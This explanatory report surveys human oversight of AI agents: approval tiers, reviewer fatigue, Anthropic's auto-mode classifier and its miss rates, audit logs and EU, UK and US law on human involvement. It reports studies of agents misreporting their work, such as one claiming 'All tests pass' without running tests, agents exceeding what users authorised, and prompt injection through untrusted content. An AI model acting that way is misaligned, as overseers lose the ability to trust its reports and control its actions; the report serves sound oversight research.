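If every action waits for approval, the agent saves little work and the clerk stops reading the requests. Designers therefore have to sort actions, usually by how much harm each could do and whether anyone could undo it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead while the system keeps the operator informed, and high-risk or irreversible ones stay pending until someone approves them. A company that describes all three tiers as human oversight should say how many of its agent's actions fall into each.

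OpenAI used a different scheme for Operator, its web-browsing agent. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch, which put the user on the loop. It declined some high-risk tasks instead of asking for approval.

The type of action isn't always enough to determine whether it should wait for a person. Paying a supplier is routine unless the account number first appeared this morning. AWS suggests combining the type of operation with signals about the particular request, such as its timing, its frequency and recent anomalies. It warns against leaving the final classification to a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent, since a fraudulent invoice could influence both. A fixed rule that compares the account number with the supplier's record doesn't have this weakness. The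 rule can't judge whether the invoice is plausible, but it only has to determine whether the clerk sees it.

The remaining consideration is how much the reviewer can handle. The comparison of approval and a log in the previous section assumed that the clerk catches 60% of wrong payments, however many prompts there are. Turan instead simulated a reviewer who gets worse with use. The chance that this reviewer stops a dangerous action at review number *ℓ* is

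*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, stops 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and stops only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A language model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and the software referred every action above a chosen score to the reviewer. Dangerous actions went ahead unseen if the software referred too few actions, and reached a reviewer who was no longer paying attention if it referred too many.

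| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, the system was safer when the reviewer saw only some of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do. The exact shares aren't a good guide for companies either, because Turan labelled two thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, and an ordinary day's invoices contain far fewer of these. The simulation does show that a company can't judge an approval rule without knowing how many prompts it will produce, since doubling the number may leave the clerk with less attention for the one that matters.

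Turan also had three versions of a language model label the same actions, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one marked 87 of the 125 actions as safe, and the cautious one marked 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but what should wait clearly depends partly on how much risk a company will accept, and better classification won't settle that.

The design of the approval prompt also affects how many actions a person can review. LangChain advises developers to make approval a single click and keep longer procedures for rejecting and editing. That saves time on harmless actions, which are the majority, but it also makes approval the easiest answer for a reviewer who hasn't read the details. Strands Agents lets a developer require the reviewer to type "confirm" instead. A company could use one click for a $40 bill and a typed confirmation for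 a new bank account.

### Drafts and pull requests

Some work waits for a person without an approval prompt. An email can wait in the drafts folder until someone sends it. Similarly, a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program, stays separate from the main version until someone merges it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro receive finished pull requests from agents, and Nuro's agents work overnight to produce them.

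Unlike a prompt in the middle of a task, this doesn't require the agent to stop and wait, and the reviewer sees the whole result at once. An invoice agent could work the same way by preparing the week's payment file for a clerk to check and upload to the bank. It wouldn't need a timeout, because no payments would go out until the clerk uploaded the file.

A pull request makes only the final step, the merge, wait for a person. While preparing it, an agent may install packages, run commands and contact other services, and those actions take effect immediately. If the agent can merge its own changes, or if the software merges them automatically after a day without objections, the merge no longer depends on a person's decision. A reviewer who receives 2,000 changed lines at once may also find them harder to check than a series of small prompts, so reviewers' limited capacity can still be a problem.

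### When a model makes the decision

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried to deal with approval fatigue by handing approval decisions to another model. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which risky actions still pause but a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, decides whether they go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

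1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the user's project, which people can review through version control.
2. For everything else, a fast first stage answers yes or no to blocking the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.
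4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running without a screen on which to ask, the software ends the process.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. When Anthropic's engineers put both back, the classifier did worse on real examples of agents overstepping. When they instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The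 drawback of withholding the explanations and results is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

Auto mode also ignores standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code, because commands under those permissions would otherwise never reach the classifier. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands.

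Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

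The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it more than doubles the share of real overeager actions that get through. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to keep the agent usable. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

The 17% represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), used tasks written to be ambiguous about what the user had authorised, and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's. Those tasks were deliberately hard, so the result doesn't give the rate for everyday work, but it suggests that 17% is not an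 upper limit.

Anthropic published newer figures in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic, so it doesn't replace the 17%. In a separate study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers, far more than the testers did.

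In another of the August results, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with the permission checks switched off.

Whether auto mode makes an agent safer depends on how the user supervised it before. In March Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been checking every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier is now also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside services. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

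Fixed rules allow most actions in auto mode without using the classifier. The classifier decides on the rest, and the user is in the loop only after the software hands a decision back. The two limits work reasonably well for an agent that is blocked repeatedly. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only ordinary work would need about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks, so an early return to the user probably means that something is wrong. But only blocks count towards the limits, so the user gets no prompt when the classifier wrongly allows an action.

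## What a log read afterwards can and cannot do

When the software lets a payment through without asking anyone, the company needs a record to find out what happened. In the invoice example, that record is the log the clerk reads on Friday, three days after the $4,800 went out. How useful the log is depends on what it contains, who wrote it, and whether anyone reads it while the company can still get the money back.

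### What the log should contain

Most software writes logs, mainly to help developers find faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these logs, which are loosely structured and may be incomplete, from audit records, which serve as evidence. Audit records all have the same fields, so an investigator can easily look up one payment or compare a thousand.

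The record of Tuesday's payment needs the exact action and its details, the authority for it, its effect and the time. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose eight fields that separate things a simpler log would merge. One field records what the model proposed and another records what the software sent, since a clerk may have edited the payment in between. A third records the effect, since the bank may have refused the order. The remaining fields cover the rules the action was checked against; the person who approved it and the prompt that person saw; the documents the agent had read; the software versions; and any other agent that delegated the task. The list of documents would let an investigator trace the new account number to the invoice it came from.

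*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the minimum log fields in a September 2026 draft standard on agent identity include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only these fields could show that the agent sent a payment at 10:00 but not where the money went.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and some model providers may forbid customers to store it. The reasoning might help explain why the agent trusted the new account number, but it can't establish what the agent did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can contain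 so much personal data that it becomes a target for attackers.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The easiest record to read is the summary an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs of the agents' actions, using 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary contained four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one in eleven of the session's actions.

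A summary has to leave things out, so that figure alone isn't alarming. But the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the agent's actions. Some summaries were also wrong. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no reliable rate for false claims, because the model they used to check claims agreed poorly with a human reader and was too lenient.

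The logs in that study came from the software around the agent, which is a better source, but that software can also miss actions. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's log for March contains three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The log has a valid signature, but it covers only the entries in the log. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the software doesn't log, the software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

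A company that pays invoices already has an independent record, its bank statement. By checking every entry in the log and the statement against the other record, the company can find logged payments that the agent never made and payments missing from the log. Other actions, such as changing an internal database, may leave no outside record unless the company sends them through a gateway that the agent doesn't control.

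The company must also prevent later changes to the log, or at least make them detectable. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. A hash chain makes changes detectable because each entry stores a short fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes Tuesday's $4,800 to $480, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly give the latest one to someone outside the company.

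These protections add little delay. The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built added about 48 millionths of a second per entry and detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests. They say it does not ensure that every action reaches the log. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, the researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain on that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

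### Four uses of a log

People want logs for several purposes, and only some require anyone to read them promptly.

| Use | Does someone have to read the log? | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing an action | Yes, or a program has to raise an alarm | While the company can still reverse the action |
| Correcting future behaviour | Yes, and someone has to change the agent or its rules | Before the next similar action |
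| Assigning responsibility | Only if something goes wrong | While the records still exist |
| Proving compliance | Only if someone checks | When an auditor, customer or regulator asks |

A company can therefore keep a log that would satisfy an auditor and still lose money every week because nobody reads it until the audit. A legal duty to record events does not by itself require anyone to review them.

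A log has limits even as proof of compliance. Suppose the company tells an auditor that a person approved every payment in March. Zhao would allow three verdicts. A single payment without an approval contradicts the claim, provided that the approval records for the relevant period are complete. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every payment and that each one had an approval. If a server failure destroyed an hour of approval records, the claim is undecidable for the payments that depended on those records, and the gap doesn't prove a violation.

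Responsibility is even harder to establish from a log. The log may show that someone using the clerk's account pressed "approve" at 9:58, but it can't show what the clerk understood. Zhao also distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's own chat window from an approval that a separate server stores together with the exact details. If only the agent's software recorded the clerk's "yes", the company has no independent record of what the clerk agreed to.

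### Detection delay and reversal window

To undo an action, the company has to notice the mistake and respond in time. The detection delay is the time between the action and someone noticing that it was wrong. The reversal window is the time during which the company can still undo the action at an acceptable cost. The detection delay plus the response time must be no longer than the reversal window.

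Some invented figures show how much the reading schedule matters. Suppose the bank can recall a payment for two days and the clerk needs half a day to arrange it. The clerk then has to find a wrong payment within a day and a half. If the clerk reads the log every *P* days, and wrong payments are equally likely at any time, the share that the clerk can reach in time is

(*W* − *s*) / *P*,

up to a maximum of 1, where *W* is the reversal window and *s* is the response time. Reading once a week gives 1.5 / 7, or about 21%. Reading every day gives 100%, although the clerk reads the same number of entries in total. In the earlier comparison of approval and a log, this share puts a ceiling on *r*, the part of the money the company can recover. A very careful clerk who reads on Fridays may save less than a fairly careless one who reads every morning.

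The company can also lengthen the window. With version control, a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file weeks after a bad edit. A deleted document can stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. An email program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and an invoice system can hold the week's payments until Friday evening. Strictly speaking, holding an action back creates a veto window, but the clerk can do the same reading as before and still stop the payment.

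Coding suits later review particularly well because most coding actions can be undone. Of the 355,942 actions in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions and forced overwrites of shared code. But that is still about one for every five sessions, and the patterns don't cover other lasting harm, such as sending a password to a stranger.

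It would be risky to assume that mistakes in other work are as easy to undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed research on agents up to August 2026 and found much better evidence for their ability to act in more places than for their ability to recover safely from errors. Some of the evidence on recovery comes only from test environments that researchers can reset, which isn't possible with a live bank account.

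### What people find when they read the records

So far, the clerk's detection rate has been an assumption. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes in a web-browsing agent's records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could intervene as the agent worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find it, and only three participants noticed. In a task that involved ordering pizza, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

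The second study was closer to the Friday log because participants returned to finished tasks and judged whether the answers were right. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants' explanations indicated that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

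For the third study, the researchers made a new display that added a checklist, highlighted evidence and links to the agent's full record. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
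| Average confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new display helped participants find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they missed one. The study had only 12 participants, so the true effects on speed and confidence could be much larger or close to zero.

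The researchers had prepared the new display by hand from the agent's record, so if the record wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist did too. This may explain some of the false confidence, and it is another reason to give the clerk the bank statement as well as a tidier log.

These sessions lasted an hour, but a clerk may read logs for years. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. There were 2,493 interactions, far more than the tutors could have supervised live.

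The tutors mostly found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and doubted that it made any difference. They had some reason to, because their comments led to only one change, in week nine, when the researchers instructed the assistant to give shorter explanations and less revealing hints. The lecturer had held back more frequent changes until the quality of the comments was clear. Tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave and asked for a common standard. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they remained unsure of its effect.

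Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced reviewing, not how many errors they caught. Their results apply mostly to the second use in the table, correcting future behaviour. If the clerk reports every Friday that the agent trusts new account numbers too easily, and nobody changes the agent, the clerk has little reason to keep reading carefully.

### Getting a program to read first

When a log has too many entries for a clerk to read, a company may ask another AI model to choose which ones the clerk should see. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models in this role on 300 software examples. In 100 of these, taken from real coding sessions, the model had to identify a decision that the user should check and point to evidence for it. The researchers hid the user's later feedback from the model and used it to decide what the model should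 have found.

The best models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of these sessions. Averaged over three models given the plain record, the rate fell from 67% for the shortest third of the sessions to 42% for the longest. Grouping related requests, actions and results raised the rate for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. In a separate demonstration, a monitor of this kind detected that a connection test had passed only because the agent's software had reused a stored response instead of contacting the live service.

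A log often contains a clue to the error that predates the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed agent runs contained something before the failure that contradicted the error, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. So nearly two thirds of all the failed runs contained a warning that no agent acted on. A clue is easier to recognise once you know that the run failed, so a monitor couldn't catch all of these in time. But alarms might still shorten the detection delay considerably, even if they missed many cases.

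### Who can read the log, and who does

Many products don't give their users much to read. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten showed detailed records of their actions along with their reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning without the detailed actions. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs. They didn't test the products, so some may have had better records than their documentation suggested, and some may have changed since.

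People don't always read all of a log they have access to. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' employer, Microsoft. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated test results as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. That can be a sensible shortcut if the results come from the testing software, but it fails if the developer relies on an agent's statement that all tests passed, as in the session where the agent ran no tests.

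### The case for reading afterwards

Despite these weaknesses, reading a log afterwards has advantages over approval. The clerk can see what happened, including a payment the bank rejected or a supplier's complaint, whereas an approver sees only what the agent intends to do. Good payments don't have to wait. The clerk can also choose what to read, so they can supervise far more actions than anyone could approve one by one.

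Reading a sample works especially well for faults that recur. If a share *p* of the payments is wrong and the clerk reads *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong payment is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a faulty rule affects 2% of 1,000 payments and the clerk reads 100 of the 1,000, the clerk has about an 87% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the clerk recognises only 13 out of 24 wrong payments, the rate at which participants in the aquarium researchers' third study found wrong answers, the chance of noticing the fault is still about 66%. But if only one of the 1,000 payments is for a fraudulent invoice, the clerk has just a 10% chance of reading it.

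A full log also lets a program search for faults that show up only when payments are compared, such as two suppliers with the same account number or a run of payments just below the $5,000 limit. The company could then read those entries first and use the random sample to find faults that nobody thought to search for.

For an irreversible action, such as a payment that can't be recovered, *r* is zero, so an approver who catches even one in ten bad actions does better than the most careful reader of the log. If the agent has sent the company's customer list to a stranger, the company may learn from the log whom to warn and how to prevent a second leak, but the stranger still has the list.

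## What laws count as human involvement

Laws on automated decisions mostly protect the people a decision affects, not the company that makes it. If the invoice agent sends $4,800 to a fraudster, the company loses its own money, and data protection law and the EU's AI Act largely let the company decide whether a clerk must approve such payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent that checks invoices and triggers payments as high-risk under the AI Act only if its work involves judging creditworthiness.

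Suppose the company has a second agent that reads 300 job applications, ranks them and prepares 280 rejections. This case is different because recruitment agents are high-risk, according to Nannini and colleagues, and the rules on automated decisions about people also apply to them. A manager at the company could approve the rejections before they go out, watch them go out and be able to stop them, or read a record of them later. Each option satisfies some legal texts but not others.

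### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

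A human can therefore be involved before the decision, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or intervene afterwards as a remedy. The remedy works like a log that someone reads only when the person harmed by the decision complains.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. If a manager presses "reject" 280 times without reading anything, the company can argue that the decisions were not solely automated, so the applicants have no right under Article 22 to contest them. That could leave applicants worse off than if no manager had been involved.

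In guidelines finalised in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, the EU's data protection authorities warned that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later suggested that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

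The second half of that test matters because a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. The approving clerk in the earlier worked comparison refused 6 payments in 1,000 and so approved 99.4%. The chance that such a clerk refuses nothing is about 30% over 200 decisions, but only 0.2% over 1,000. A year without a refusal is therefore hard to explain, though a reviewer who is really involved might go a month without one. To show that its reviewers are really involved, a company needs records of what they looked at.

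In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on another way to avoid Article 22, in case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative score, an automatically calculated estimate of how likely the person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low.

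The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal of a loan counted as a decision, a loan officer's involvement could take the refusal outside Article 22. The applicant would also struggle to learn how the score worked, because the lender generally wouldn't know and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

A loan officer whose signature the lender requires is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but under SCHUFA the automated decision may already have happened before the officer signs. Similarly, the hiring agent's ranking could be the real decision if the manager nearly always follows it. However, the court set no threshold for relying "strongly" on a score, and it left open how the ruling applies within one company, since the case involved two organisations. There, a court might reach the same result more directly by finding that the manager's involvement was only token.

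### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

UK statute has a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision has counted as solely automated since 5 February 2026 if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated individual decisionmaking* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, now contains the same words.

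The same reform made automation easier. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may now generally make significant decisions without a human, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The test of meaningful involvement therefore mostly determines whether people get these safeguards, and only sometimes whether the company may automate the decision.

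The ICO issued draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision,
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and
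- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision about an individual. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The involvement also has to come before the company applies the decision, while the person can still change it. In the ICO's example of sufficient involvement, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

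Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as human involvement. But if a person sets a simple rule and the software only applies it, the ICO treats the decision as the person's, not the software's. A company that tells its agent to reject any driver without a licence has arguably made that decision. If it tells the agent to reject weak candidates, the agent has to evaluate each person, so somebody must review the result for the human involvement to be meaningful.

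Reading a log on Friday fails this test, however carefully the manager reads it, because the rejections have already gone out. Holding the rejections for approval meets the timing requirement, but a manager who approves all 280 in a minute fails the rest of the test. A veto window is harder to classify because the result depends on what the manager does each time. If the manager reads every application before the deadline and stops the bad rejections, the process seems to satisfy the draft guidance, which doesn't require a signature. If the manager is ill that day and the rejections go out anyway, they are solely automated decisions.

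The draft guidance appears stricter than current practice. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance isn't binding law, but the regulator will use it to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### Oversight and logs in the EU AI Act

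Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

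These powers let a person intervene, but they don't require an output to wait for approval. The hiring agent could send rejections by default while a trained manager watches and can stop or reverse them. But Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For an action that is fast, harmful and irreversible, a regulator could reasonably conclude that only prior approval would be effective.

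The Act explicitly requires confirmation in one case. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a watch list, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which include some of the most likely users, where the requirement would be disproportionate.

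Article 12 separately requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and users to keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. Article 26 also requires users to monitor the system, but none of the three articles sets a schedule for reading the logs or requires anyone to examine each entry. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified the match, so it serves as evidence of their approval.

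None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses that Annex III lists, including recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification,
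- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, and
- 2 August 2030 for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Other systems on the market before the relevant start date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could install a hiring agent in November 2027 and never have to comply with Article 14 unless it significantly changed the design.

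The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. But it allows the Commission to limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 for certain products whose own safety laws give at least equal protection.

Companies also have little official help in applying Article 14 to agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises parts of the Act, had published no guidance on agents by early 2026, and that the standard on logging and oversight was still a working draft. The original Act does not define "agent", and the Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only as an example in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

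### Human judgment over the use of force

US weapons policy sets a still more flexible standard. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level for every situation. According to the same paper, human judgment requires broader involvement in how, when, where and why the military uses the weapon, not manual control of it.

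A commander might therefore satisfy the directive by deciding in the morning where a weapon may operate and what kind of target it may attack, even if nobody approves the shot it fires at noon. This is similar to the manager deciding in January that the agent could pay any invoice under $5,000. The directive also excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it sets no rule for most military uses of AI agents.

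The current version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons dates from January 2023 but may soon be replaced. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish reprint of a Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The 90 days ended in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

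The Pentagon's separate doctrine on choosing targets has already changed. An unpublished revision from April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the English version of the Bloomberg report. The doctrine contrasts these with present "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true today, but the official's would be false by the doctrine's definition if the military adopts the systems it envisions.

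Congress may make the directive's standard harder to abandon. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The phrase would then bind the department, but it would be no more precise.

The Pentagon is stricter about its own software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 requires humans to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. The difference makes some sense because a code change can usually wait a day, while a response to an incoming missile can't. Still, the instruction shows that a government can write a plain approval rule when it wants to.

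### Whether any law requires approval of every action

A few of these texts require a human decision before a particular kind of effect, but none requires an agent to wait for approval before every action.

| Rule | What it requires | Does anything have to wait for a person? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real human involvement in significant decisions about people, unless an exception applies | Yes, where no exception applies | In force |
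| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards for the person affected | Usually not, because the company can provide the safeguards instead | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | Not in general | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people to confirm a remote biometric match | Yes, with exemptions for some authorities | Starts December 2027 |
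| AI Act, logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic records, normally kept for six months | No | Start December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that allow appropriate human judgment | No | In force, update pending |
| Pentagon software instruction | Approval of AI-generated changes to critical functions | Yes | In force |

Agent software pauses before an action, but data protection law applies to decisions. The hiring agent might put all 280 rejections into one request to send email. The manager would then see one approval prompt, but under the ICO's draft they would have to review 280 decisions, which would take 14 hours at three minutes each. A company that wants the manager's involvement to count should show them each application before the ranking becomes a rejection. If it can't spare the 14 hours, in the UK it can usually let the agent decide and give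 applicants the safeguards, which is more honest than a token approval.

Many of the actions that worry an agent's owner don't involve a decision about a person. Deleting a database or paying a false invoice can be disastrous without falling under Article 22, and a general office agent will often fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy", from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. Where neither Article 22 nor the high-risk rules apply, the company has to choose the approval rule itself.

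### Whether oversight protects people better than approval

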